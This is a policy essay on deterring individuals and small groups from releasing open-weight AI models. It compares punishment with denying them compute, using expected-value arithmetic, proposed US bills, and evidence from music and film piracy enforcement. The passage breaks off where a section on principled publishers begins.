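# Deterring grassroots AI releasers: denying capability or threatening punishment

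## Releases that cannot be recalled, and two ways to deter them

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A model has open weights when its developer publishes those numbers so that anyone can download, change and run it. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have published models this way, and so have many people with far fewer resources. A grassroots releaser is a person or informal group, without a large firm's resources, that publishes, modifies or passes on model weights. Some grassroots releasers do this because they believe nobody should be able to keep a powerful technology from the public.

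Most grassroots AI releases are lawful, and many are useful. A release becomes a policy problem when a government concludes that the model would do serious harm if widely available, for instance by helping users make biological weapons or break into computer networks. The government can then threaten releasers with penalties or try to keep the capability out of their reach. Military strategists faced a similar choice early in the nuclear age, and the terms "deterrence by punishment" and "deterrence by denial" come from them.

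### Why nobody can undo a release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, limit how many requests a customer sends, close an account, repair a safeguard or switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the company can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. Whoever holds the copy can alter it, remove its safety mechanisms and pass on the result, all without the developer's knowledge.

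Websites that host model files can still take them down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, such removals are a significant barrier for casual users, but a motivated person can look for copies that others have stored or uploaded elsewhere. Licence terms are an even weaker barrier. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

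Policymakers therefore have to act before the weights are released or prepare for the copies that will remain, for example by having DNA-synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, concludes that irreversibility makes every step before release more important. It also makes mistakes more serious. Zhang cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

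### How a model comes into public hands

The first step, pretraining, is by far the most expensive. A developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts its weights to improve its predictions. The main cost is compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and often measure a stock of hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which only rich companies and states can afford. An upstream release occurs when the well-resourced developer that trained a model publishes its weights.

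Groups without a data centre might avoid this expense through decentralized training, in which many separately owned computers train a single model together over the internet.

Everything after pretraining is cheaper. Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model at a small fraction of the original cost. It can teach a model medical note-taking or an under-resourced language, and it can also remove a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort of altering a model's outputs this way as minimal. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a skilled developer can do such work with one multi-chip machine and free tools. They add that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial compute and expertise, which limits this work to professional teams and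 richer actors. Distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another way to get some of the stronger model's ability without paying for its development.

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A model with 70 billion weights fills about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, with some loss of quality. A hobbyist can do this at home for many models. Someone who copies, compresses or repackages a model that others trained is a redistributor, and needs neither a data centre nor the developer's permission.

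Then someone uploads the files to a hosting site such as Hugging Face, GitHub or the Chinese platform ModelScope, and anyone can download them. Uploading costs almost nothing. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face alone held more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025.

The cost of taking part thus falls from hundreds of millions of dollars for pretraining to almost zero for downloading a model. Tse and colleagues stress that people at the cheap end depend on work done at the expensive end. An ordinary user does not need to know how to remove a safeguard if one professional team has already removed it and put the altered copy online.

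Weights could also be stolen or leaked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but judged that the security of AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

### Punishment and denial

*Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (Nye, 2017) defines deterrence as making someone believe that an act will leave them worse off. *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961) distinguishes two kinds: deterrence by punishment, which discourages an act by threatening a penalty afterwards, and deterrence by denial, which does so by making the act unlikely to succeed.

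Snyder had the defence of Western Europe in mind. NATO could threaten to answer a Soviet invasion with nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, which is punishment, or it could station enough troops in Europe to stop the invaders from taking territory, which is denial. Yamashita describes the trade-off in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. Nuclear retaliation would have hurt far more, but Soviet leaders had reason to doubt that the United States would carry it out when that would invite a nuclear reply. Resistance by troops already in Europe would have done less damage but was much more likely.

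Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* illustrates denial with a parked car. The prospect of prison deters a thief by punishment, while a steering lock or an empty back seat deters by denial, because the thief expects to fail or gain little and looks for an easier target. Swan also counts security cameras as denial, but they can deter by punishment too, since they help the police find the thief afterwards. Snyder had conceded in 1959 that no perfectly sharp line divides the two functions.

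A prison sentence for uploading the weights of a forbidden model would be an example of deterrence by punishment. A rule that kept unvetted buyers from getting large quantities of AI chips would aim to deter by denial, because a group that could not hope to train a dangerous model would have little reason to start.

### Denial and prevention

Both kinds of deterrence work on what a person expects. In a passage that Yamashita quotes, Snyder distinguishes deterrence, which acts on an enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces the enemy's capability. Alex Wilner makes the same point in *Deterrence in the 21st Century*, a collection edited by Ouellet, D’Agata and Stewart. He writes that "Defeat is not deterrence," because people who are deterred can still choose to act and decide against it, while people who have lost the means have no choice left.

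Prevention means making an act impossible, whether or not the actor is discouraged from trying. A visible steering lock deters thieves, whereas a hidden immobiliser doesn't deter a thief who doesn't know it is there but still stops him from driving the car away.

The same measure can serve as both deterrence by denial and prevention. Suppose a government limits who may buy or rent large numbers of AI chips. The limit deters a group that hears of it and drops its plan, and it prevents a release by a group that tries anyway but never obtains the chips. Deterrence by denial fails when the group has not heard of the limit, thinks it can get around it, or does not care about the odds. Prevention can still work in all of these cases, provided the limit is effective in practice. The case for withholding capability from committed releasers therefore rests mostly on prevention, since poor odds do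 not discourage people who will try regardless.

Denial also works only for a limited time. Wirtz (2018) observes in *How Does Nuclear Deterrence Differ from Conventional Deterrence?* that a threat resting on conventional forces lasts only until the opponent sees a practical way around them, as Hitler did once he believed that a rapid armoured attack would break France and Britain. Training methods that need fewer chips could undermine chip limits in the same way.

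### Two releasers whom threats may not reach

Wilner lists several preconditions for deterrence. The party being threatened must weigh gains against losses, prefer inaction under some conditions, and receive the threat. The party making the threat needs the ability and resolve to carry it out. Deterrence also works best against a known adversary. Two kinds of grassroots releaser seem not to meet these conditions.

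Threats of punishment may not deter a releaser who welcomes sanctions. For someone who regards publication as a duty, a trial may bring an audience, standing among like-minded people, and apparent proof that the authorities have something to suppress. The punishment then becomes a benefit, and a harsher penalty could make release more attractive. How many releasers think like this is an empirical question, and sounding defiant online is weak evidence that someone is willing to go to prison.

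People who act from conviction may still be deterred by challenges to their justification. Wilner calls this deterrence by de-legitimization and treats it as a third route alongside punishment and denial. His work concerns terrorism, which is far graver than publishing a model, but the same logic applies. Al-Qaida used suicide attacks but took great trouble to justify them in religious terms, so opponents could attack the justification. A releaser who publishes for the public's benefit might likewise listen to good evidence that a particular model would hurt the public, especially from people who otherwise favour openness.

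The other hard case is the releaser whom nobody can identify. Attribution, or establishing who carried out an act, is difficult online. Nye quotes William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defence, as saying that a missile comes with a return address but a computer virus generally does not. Many observers blamed Russia for an intrusion that took 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, but by 2015 the US Justice Department had identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. For model weights, Tse and colleagues describe techniques that infer which original model a modified copy descends from, and watermarks that developers can place in the weights. People can defeat both with some effort. Even when the techniques work, they trace the model's ancestry but don't identify the person who uploaded it.

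Nye's conclusion is less bleak than his examples. He treats attribution as a matter of degree, because offenders can never be sure how good the investigators are, and that doubt deters some of them. He adds that attribution problems do not hinder denial. A steering lock, for example, works even if nobody can identify the car thief.

How much these two cases matter depends on the standard of success. Nye contrasts nuclear deterrence, which aims at total prevention, with the deterrence of crime, where governments tolerate many failures. Model weights resemble nuclear weapons in this one respect, because a single failure can be enough to make a model public. A penalty that stopped nineteen out of twenty would-be car thieves would be very successful, but if it stopped nineteen out of twenty would-be releasers who all held the same file, the last one would still release the model.

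### The argument for controlling capability

From here the case for denying capability runs in four steps. Each rests on evidence that comes later.

1. Threats of punishment fail against releasers who welcome sanctions and against those whom nobody can identify. *Working out whether a threat of punishment can stop a releaser* examines the reasoning, including a formal test of threats, and *Checking the theory against past crackdowns on files, code and drug ingredients* turns to the historical record.
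2. The capability that these releasers want to spread depends on scarce inputs, above all the compute for pretraining. This is the matter of *Finding out whether grassroots groups train models or mainly pass them on*.
3. Governments can control those inputs, and for long enough to be worth the trouble. *Restricting access to the computing power that training needs* deals with the means of control, *Estimating how long compute limits hold as training gets cheaper* with its duration.
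4. Therefore governments should control the inputs. *Limiting what well-resourced firms release* applies this to published weights, and *What denial and punishment can each achieve* compares the results.

Chip limits are the obvious remedy if grassroots releasers pretrain powerful models themselves, because chips are then the scarce input. But if they mainly redistribute models that companies have published, they depend on companies' decisions to publish, and chip limits would affect them only indirectly, through the companies.

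The argument is also limited, because threats that fail against an anonymous idealist can still work on a hosting platform or an AI company, which has an address, assets and a reputation to lose. Showing that governments can control an input would also leave open whether the benefits of control outweigh its drawbacks.

### What open release is worth to its defenders

One drawback is the loss of what open weights make possible. Tse and colleagues note that some research on how models work internally and how to make them safe needs direct access to the weights. Outsiders who can only send questions to a company's server cannot do this research. Access also lets independent researchers check a developer's claims about its own model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists safety research and the decentralization of power among the benefits of open-weight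 models, though it warns that anyone can tamper with them.

Defenders of openness also care about competition. A small company, or a university in a poor country, can build on a published model that it could not afford to train, so a few firms don't get to decide who may use the technology and for what. Users also become less dependent on suppliers. A hospital can run a model on its own machines and keep patients' records in the building. No company can later change that copy, raise its price or withdraw it, and this permanence, which worries governments, is a large part of the attraction for these users.

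## Working out whether a threat of punishment can stop a releaser

The argument for controlling capability starts from the claim that some people will release a model whatever the punishment. Economists usually examine claims like this with a method that Gary Becker popularized in the late 1960s. They assume that a potential offender weighs what they expect to gain from an act against what they expect to lose.

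Let b be the value of the release to the releaser, p the chance that the authorities identify and punish them, and s the cost of the sanction to them. The person releases the weights if

b − p × s > 0

The units are arbitrary because only relative sizes matter. The value b includes everything the releaser cares about. For someone who believes that wide access to AI protects the public from powerful companies, b may be large even if the release earns them nothing. A threat works only if the sanction s is greater than b/p, so the less often the authorities catch people, the harsher it has to be.

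Deterrence depends on the releaser's own estimates. If investigators can trace most uploads but uploaders believe they can't, the threat deters nobody until the first arrests become known. The formula also leaves out attitudes to risk. A weaker threat than the formula suggests will deter someone who dreads even a small chance of prison, while someone who likes taking risks will need a stronger one.

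### One threat, three releasers

Suppose that a release is worth 10 to each of three potential releasers.

| Releaser | p | s | b − p × s | Effect of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm | 0.9 | 50 | 10 − 45 = −35 | Deters |
| An anonymous individual | 0.02 | 50 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Fails to deter |
| Someone who values the sanction | 0.9 | −5 | 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 | Encourages release |

The firm has premises, bank accounts and employees who can testify, so it is very unlikely to escape notice. Any sanction above about 11 would deter it, which leaves the government a wide margin for error.

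The anonymous individual faces the same sanction of 50, but with a 2% chance of punishment, the expected penalty is only 1. The government would need a sanction above 500 to deter this person, ten times the one the firm faces. That is rarely possible when the original penalty is already severe, since nobody can serve ten long prison sentences or pay a fine of ten times their wealth. The government could instead improve detection. With the sanction still at 50, the threat would start to work once the chance of punishment rose above 20%, which is a demanding target but far short of certainty.

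Better enforcement makes release more attractive to a person who values the sanction. The release is worth 10 to them if the authorities could never catch them, 14.5 at a 90% chance of punishment, and 15 if punishment is certain.

How common this third type is depends on what goes into the figure of −5, which is the harm the person suffers from the sanction minus what they gain from it. Suppose a fine and a short jail term do them 3 units of harm, while the publicity and the admiration of like-minded people are worth 8. If the government instead imposes a long prison sentence with a harm of 30, and the admiration stays at 8, the net harm is 22. The release is then worth 10 − 19.8 = −9.8, so the threat deters them. The harsher penalty fails to deter them only if the admiration also grows, in this example to about 19 or more. That can happen when people rally around an obscure uploader because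 the sentence seems excessive. But many people who would enjoy a trial would not enjoy a long imprisonment, so a releaser who welcomes mild sanctions may still fear severe ones. The government can also reduce what the releaser gains from punishment by choosing a quiet civil penalty over a public trial.

### Adding denial to the calculation

Suppose the government also makes the capability hard to obtain, so that the releaser who values the sanction has only a 5% chance of succeeding and must spend money and effort worth 2 to try. Whether this deters them depends on when the government punishes.

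If punishment applies only to successful releases, the attempt is worth 0.05 × 14.5 − 2, or about −1.3. The person has no reason to try, so denial has deterred someone whom the threat of punishment alone encouraged. A weaker barrier would also work, as long as it kept the chance of success below about 14%.

If the government also punishes failed attempts, the person can get the punishment they want without releasing anything. The value of trying is now 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 from the possible release, plus 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from the punishment, minus the cost of 2. The total is 3, so they try. Cutting the chance of success to zero would still leave 2.5, so making the release less likely to succeed can no longer discourage this person. Unless the government can raise the cost of trying above 5, it has to rely on prevention.

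Criminal law ordinarily punishes attempts at serious offences, because police would otherwise have to wait for the harm before acting. That reason is especially strong when a release can't be reversed. A government that expects releasers to be defiant might still prefer to seize their equipment and close their accounts without prosecuting them.

The money and time an attempt takes matter as much as its chance of success. A group that wants to train a large model has to spend heavily before it knows whether it will succeed, so poor odds strongly discourage it. Re-uploading a file takes a few minutes. If the money and time needed are worth 0.01 instead of 2, and only successful attempts are punished, trying is worthwhile at any chance of success above 0.07%. Denial can therefore deter people from training models while doing almost nothing to deter them from passing models on.

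### Why a threat has to deter nearly everyone

The calculation so far covers one person. Suppose 1,000 people could release a dangerous model and each has a 0.5% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.7%. The chance of at least one release is therefore about 99.3%.

A threat that persuaded half of these people to give up the idea would cut the expected number of releases from 5 to 2.5, but the chance that at least one of the remaining 500 released the model would still be 92%. To bring that chance down to 10%, the threat would have to deter all but 21 people, or cut everyone's chance of releasing the model from one in 200 to about one in 9,500.

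These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has counted the potential releasers of a dangerous model or measured their intentions. The assumption of independence is a bigger problem because grassroots groups draw on the same source models, so they tend to gain or lack the opportunity together.

Suppose that none of the 1,000 people can train the model, and that all of them depend on one company, which has a 40% chance of publishing it. If the company publishes, each person has a 1.25% chance of releasing a dangerous version. If it doesn't, nobody can. Each person's overall chance is still 0.5%, but the chance of at least one dangerous release is now 40% instead of 99.3%. Because the people share a source, their number matters much less than whether the company publishes. Deterring half of them lowers the chance of a dangerous release only to 39.9%, while halving the chance that the company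 publishes lowers it to 20%.

An average can also hide a few determined people. A group of 1,000 with an average chance of 0.5% might consist of five who are certain to act and 995 who never would. At least one release would then be certain, and a general threat aimed at all 1,000 would achieve nothing unless it changed the minds of those five. But if investigators could find the five, their task would be manageable. Large numbers make prevention hardest when the inclination to release is thinly spread and anyone might have it.

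### The case that some people are beyond threats

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), uses the same arithmetic to argue that some technologies would be disastrous in a world like today's. He asks what would have happened if physicists had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Any large population will include some people who would use such a bomb, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it "the apocalyptic residual", and by definition a threat of punishment would do little to deter them.

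Bostrom does not expect harsher penalties to solve the problem. In the milder of his two versions of the story, governments execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials, and many cities are still destroyed. He concludes that a general ability to survive such inventions would require more effective global governance and far stronger preventive policing, with surveillance and interception good enough to stop nearly every forbidden act. For particular dangers he suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies synthesize DNA for customers so that nobody needs to own a synthesis machine. This measure denies capability in the sense that matters for model weights.

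Whether a threat of punishment is enough depends heavily on how destructive one success would be. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. He thinks civilization might cope if the result were a single small nuclear device, but would probably not last more than a few years if it were a biological agent that could kill billions after one release. He leaves open whether any such technology can be discovered, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that none can. The argument is therefore weak against open models whose worst misuse would do limited damage, however many people can release them.

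Grassroots releasers also differ from the apocalyptic residual. Most of those who act from conviction expect their releases to do good, which makes them easier to reason with but probably also more numerous, because decent people can share the motive. In Bostrom's story, for example, someone who opposes the government's ban on nuclear physics publishes the secret, perhaps believing that the benefits outweigh the risks. This person doesn't destroy any cities, but gives the means to people who would. If a model really could help someone build a biological weapon, the danger would come from the combination of a well-meaning releaser and a malicious user who could never have obtained the model alone.

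A second version of the case comes from national security. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose deterrence for powerful states and nonproliferation for everyone else. If a state tries to dominate the world through AI, they expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert tampering to attacks on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare it to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. Most of the sabotage they describe is closer to denial than to punishment, since it would make the project fail, but they also mention threats against a state's other assets.

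Hendrycks and colleagues recommend limiting the capabilities of what they call rogue actors because such actors are "less predictable" than states. They want governments to track advanced AI chips, developers to guard the weights of their most capable models, and AI companies to build in safeguards against misuse.

Unpredictability is a weaker premise than immunity to threats. In the formula, an actor is unpredictable if nobody else knows their b and s, but the true values may well be ordinary. The best defence of the premise is that a government can study a handful of rival states closely but not thousands of unknown individuals, so it needs a policy that works even if some of them are indifferent to punishment.

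Hendrycks and colleagues also define rogue actors narrowly, as terrorist groups and small pariah states, which excludes a hobbyist who publishes a compressed model. They come closer to the grassroots releaser when they list "ideological leaks" among the hard problems of protecting AI developers' secrets, and when they warn that open-weight models increase the risk of malicious use. Extending their argument to releasers requires evidence that a particular release would give terrorists something they could not otherwise get.

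The plan for denying chips to terrorists also relies on punishment. If inspectors found chips in unauthorized hands, the offending party would face fines, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments. These threats are aimed at people who trade in chips for money, and deterring them would be enough to keep chips from the terrorists.

### What research on deterring terrorists adds

Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva argue in *Deterring Terrorism* (2006) that even terrorists who are willing to die have something to lose, because they care intensely about their cause. A government may therefore still be able to deter them by threatening their political goals. The paper disputed a view that many officials and scholars expressed after the attacks of September 2001, that deterrence was useless against terrorists because they seemed irrational, willing to die, and impossible to find.

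They illustrate this with the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist movement in the southern Philippines that was negotiating with Manila for self-government. Cooperating with al-Qaida's regional allies would have put that aim at risk by drawing in the United States, so the movement had a reason to keep its distance. The authorities could deter it this way without making its fighters afraid for their lives, but they had to offer a better outcome in return for restraint, since a group that expects the same treatment either way has no reason to hold back.

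Alex Wilner, whose preconditions for deterrence appeared earlier, adds that a terrorist attack may need financiers, recruiters, smugglers, landlords and weapon builders. Most of them don't want to die or go to prison, and a government can threaten each of them separately.

A threat can more easily stop a release that depends on helpers. If any one of 1,000 people can release a model alone, a threat has to stop all of them, but if a project needs five people and can't replace any of them, stopping one is enough. Suppose each of the five independently has a 90% chance of staying with the project. The chance that all five stay is then 59%. If a threat cuts each person's chance to 50%, the chance that all five stay falls to 3%.

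Training a large model resembles the second situation. It needs people to supply or rent out the chips, pay for electricity, prepare the data and keep the software running, and several of them will have companies or careers to protect. A cloud provider, much like the firm in the table, has little to gain from one customer's project and a great deal to lose. Passing on an existing file takes far fewer helpers, perhaps only a hosting site, and a determined person can skip that by sending the file directly to others. Terrorism research therefore offers more hope of deterring groups that train models than groups that redistribute them.

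Threats against a cause are harder to apply to AI releasers. People who value open AI could have good reason to discourage a reckless release, because legislators might restrict open weights generally if a published model helped someone commit an atrocity. But the Moro Islamic Liberation Front had leaders who could negotiate and give orders, while open-model communities mostly have maintainers and moderators, who can exclude a member from a project but cannot stop that member from uploading a file elsewhere. Threatening the whole community's aims may also look like collective punishment and win sympathy for the releaser it was meant to isolate.

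Both bodies of research suggest that people who are wholly indifferent to consequences are rare. Even an attacker who has accepted death usually cares whether the attack succeeds and how supporters will judge it. A releaser who isn't deterred by a fine may care about a job, a visa, a reputation for careful work or the trust of collaborators. These concerns give governments and communities more leverage than the single figure s implies. But they don't make anonymous releasers easier to find, and a single release is still enough for deterrence to fail.

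### Penalties that individual releasers and downloaders face in the United States

US criminal law applies to individual releasers mainly through offences that Congress created for other purposes. Someone who steals a company's weights risks up to ten years in prison for theft of trade secrets. Distributing instructions for making a weapon of mass destruction, with the intent that another person use them in a violent crime, carries up to twenty years. Because of that intent requirement, the offence would rarely cover a person who publishes a general-purpose model in the hope of doing good. Wilful breaches of export controls carry up to twenty years and a fine of up to $1 million for individuals, but the export regulations have generally excluded published software and technology. A person who lawfully obtains a model and publicly posts a modified copy has therefore faced little risk of federal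 prosecution.

Senator Josh Hawley introduced a much broader prohibition in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model caused a sensation. His *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would ban importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China into the United States, and exporting such technology to China. The bill's definition covers anything that could contribute to AI capabilities, and the ban has no exception for published material.

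TechInformed (2025), a technology news site, reported that the bill would prohibit Americans from downloading models such as DeepSeek R1, with prison sentences of up to twenty years and fines of $1 million for individuals. The bill applies the existing criminal penalties for export violations, including the twenty-year maximum, to people who act wilfully. Its text doesn't mention downloading or any prison term. It also leaves "importation" undefined, so a court or the Commerce Department would have to decide whether a download counts. If it does, an ordinary user who knowingly downloaded a Chinese model could in principle face the same maximum sentence as a smuggler.

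A separate part of the bill covers research. An American who intentionally develops AI with a Chinese university, company or government body, or transfers AI research to one, could face a fine of up to $1 million, the loss of federal grants and contracts, and five years without federal financial assistance. This part provides for no imprisonment, but it would add the offence to the list of "aggravated felonies" in immigration law, which can lead to deportation. For a researcher with permanent residence, the risk of deportation may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

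Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, objected that the bill could stifle American innovation and weaken the technical lead it was supposed to protect. Congress has shown little interest in passing it. As of June 2026, the tracking site WTFVote listed no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill concerning the most advanced AI systems, whatever their country of origin. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to twenty years in prison for individuals who violate the bill's bans or try to get around them, and compares this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

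The bill covers superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of these traits, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, the bill bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one such trait. The criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

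The word "possess" matters most for grassroots releasers. A redistributor who keeps a copy of a forbidden model on a home computer would be breaking the law before uploading anything, as would everyone who had downloaded it. The number of people affected would depend on how courts and regulators read the list of traits. Reason argues that systems already in use meet the description, since the bill's sponsors said that current models can automate research and hack into computers. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar spoke of a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, limited to AI that designs and builds better AI.

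Another pending proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, relies on fines. According to LegisLetter's summary, anyone who deploys an advanced AI system without complying with a federal testing programme would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A daily fine gives a company that runs a service a reason to switch it off, but it is poorly suited to open weights because a releaser who regrets the upload has no way to end the deployment.

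All three bills will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass them first. Their sponsors could reintroduce them, so the design of the penalties still matters.

Long maximum sentences raise the severity of punishment, s, but not its probability, p. A twenty-year sentence amounts to an expected eighteen years for someone with a 90% chance of punishment, but less than five months for an anonymous uploader with a 2% chance. Both the Hawley bill and the Sanders-Casar bill also penalize attempts, so denial would not discourage a person who wants a trial, since a failed attempt could still lead to one.

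A threat of punishment is also less likely to stop a release if possession carries the same maximum penalty. Under the Sanders-Casar summary, the maximum is twenty years for either possessing or deploying a forbidden model. Judges could still give shorter sentences for possession, but someone who already has the file and fears the maximum would add little to their legal risk by publishing it. Much lighter penalties for possession, or immunity for people who delete their copies, would give that person a reason not to publish.

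## Checking the theory against past crackdowns on files, code and drug ingredients

The bills before Congress rely on long maximum sentences, but research on ordinary crime gives reason to doubt that the length of a sentence is what deters people. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence*, which summarizes a 2013 essay by the Carnegie Mellon University criminologist Daniel Nagin, even a very harsh penalty does little to deter people who think they will probably get away with the crime, while police can deter crime by making capture seem more certain. A 2024 review from the American research company NSI ranks the likelihood, speed and severity of punishment as deterrents, in that order.

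One explanation for this ranking is that an arrest can lose someone their job or their family's respect, however short the sentence that follows. Releasers who act from conviction may not suffer those losses if the people they respect admire what they did, so better detection might deter them less than it deters burglars.

Copyright enforcement comes closer to the problem of model weights than ordinary policing does, because it concerns files that anyone can copy.

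### Suing and identifying file sharers

In September 2003 the American recording industry began suing people who shared music online. It had taken action against about 35,000 people by the end of 2008, when it announced it would stop suing them. Most settled for a few thousand dollars. A few fought and lost far more, including Jammie Thomas-Rasset, who ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs. But surveys found that tens of millions of Americans downloaded music, so the chance of a lawsuit was well below 1%.

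Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied how file sharers reacted to the early legal threats. According to *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020), they found that people became less inclined to share infringing files, but most of the music remained available. Deterring many sharers didn't make the songs hard to find because a song stays available as long as some people keep sharing it.

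Sweden tried to raise file sharers' chance of getting caught with a law that took effect on 1 April 2009. It let copyright holders obtain the personal details of suspected infringers, whom they had previously known only by their internet addresses. TorrentFreak's *Anti-Piracy Law Boosted Music Sales, Plunged Internet Traffic* (2014) recounts that a Swedish internet exchange reported a significant drop in traffic one day later.

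Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and music sales*, measured the law's effect by comparing Sweden with Norway and Finland, which had no such reform at the time. If all three countries would otherwise have followed similar trends, any sudden gap between Sweden and its neighbours reflects the law. They found that internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36% during the first six months. Total traffic is only a rough measure of piracy because it includes other online activity, but the rise in music sales also suggests that piracy fell.

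The effects then almost disappeared. Danaher and colleagues attribute the return to normal sales to lax enforcement. Some Swedish internet providers had begun deleting the records that linked addresses to customers, and an early case brought by audiobook publishers went to the EU's Court of Justice, which did not rule until April 2012. The law seems to have worked while people believed it would expose them, and to have stopped working when few saw anyone punished. A government that threatens anonymous releasers could expect the same result unless it identified some of them.

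Other evidence on punishing users is mixed. France introduced a scheme that gave people two warnings before a penalty, and one study found that digital music sales rose by about 25%. A later study of similar laws in six countries found no increase in cinema revenue.

### Closing and blocking distributors

Governments can also act against the sites that distribute files. Megaupload let people store files and share links to them, and at its height it reportedly carried 4% of the world's internet traffic. On 19 January 2012 the US Justice Department shut it down and seized its servers, which held about 25 petabytes (25 million gigabytes) of data, much of it pirated.

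Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, compared digital film sales across 12 countries where Megaupload's popularity had varied widely before it was closed. In December 2011, about 17% of internet users in Spain had visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with under 2% in the United States. After the closure, sales rose most where the site had been most popular, as would be expected if the closure pushed people towards legal films. Across the 12 countries, the closure raised major studios' revenue from digital sales and rentals by 6.5–8.5% over the following 18 weeks. The same comparison a year later, when no closure took place, showed no such pattern.

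The estimate covers only digital film revenue, and Danaher and Smith do not know whether the increase lasted beyond those 18 weeks. It also includes the effect on other file-hosting companies, some of which changed their policies after the closure. Megaupload had allegedly paid people who uploaded popular files, and some competitors may have stopped doing so. These companies had premises and revenue to lose, so prosecuting one could deter the rest.

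Closing a site that only links to files has achieved much less. When German authorities shut down Kino.to, a popular directory of pirated films, users moved to other sites, new directories appeared, and legal viewing did not increase. The films were still on other companies' servers, so anyone could build a replacement cheaply.

Website blocking also leaves the files in place. A court orders internet providers to stop their customers from reaching a site, but the site stays online. Danaher and colleagues studied three rounds of blocking in the United Kingdom, including one in 2014 for which they followed 24,620 people. In each round, they compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never visited them, assuming that the two groups' habits would have changed in similar ways without the blocks. The results depended on how many sites the courts blocked together.

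| Year | Sites blocked | Visits to other pirate sites | Use of VPNs to get around the block | Visits to paid streaming sites by affected users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | Rose | Rose | No lasting change |
| 2013 | 19 | Fell for file-hosting sites, but not for torrent sites | Rose | Rose by about 8% |
| 2014 | 53 | Fell | Unclear | Rose by 7–12% |

A VPN lets a person reach a blocked site by routing their connection through another computer, often abroad. Torrent sites help users download files from one another, so the films don't need to be stored on a central server.

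Blocking one site sent people to its competitors, but blocking many made piracy inconvenient enough that some people paid instead. Danaher and colleagues considered whether the larger rounds of blocking had frightened people. Fear of the law should have reduced every kind of piracy, but visits to torrent sites did not fall in 2013. Visits to file-hosting sites did, and their contents had become harder to find because the courts had blocked directories that linked to them. Inconvenience is therefore the more likely explanation, which makes the blocks a form of denial.

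That denial was far from complete. In the 2014 data, 122 people had visited the blocked sites more than 50 times a month before the block. Afterward, they still averaged about 16 monthly visits to those sites and 62 to other pirate sites, down from 85 and 179. The study covers only three months after each round of blocking, so it can't show whether users later learned to get around the blocks.

The film industry has a stake in these results, and its main American trade body helps fund the Carnegie Mellon research centre behind both the Megaupload and the blocking studies. In TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, Danaher says the centre guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds. The null result for The Pirate Bay gives that assurance some support, because the industry is unlikely to have wanted that finding.

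### Three publishers who accepted the legal risk

Most file sharers wanted free music and weren't trying to defy a government. Phil Zimmermann, Alexandra Elbakyan and Cody Wilson are closer to the committed releaser, because each published something on principle and under their own name.

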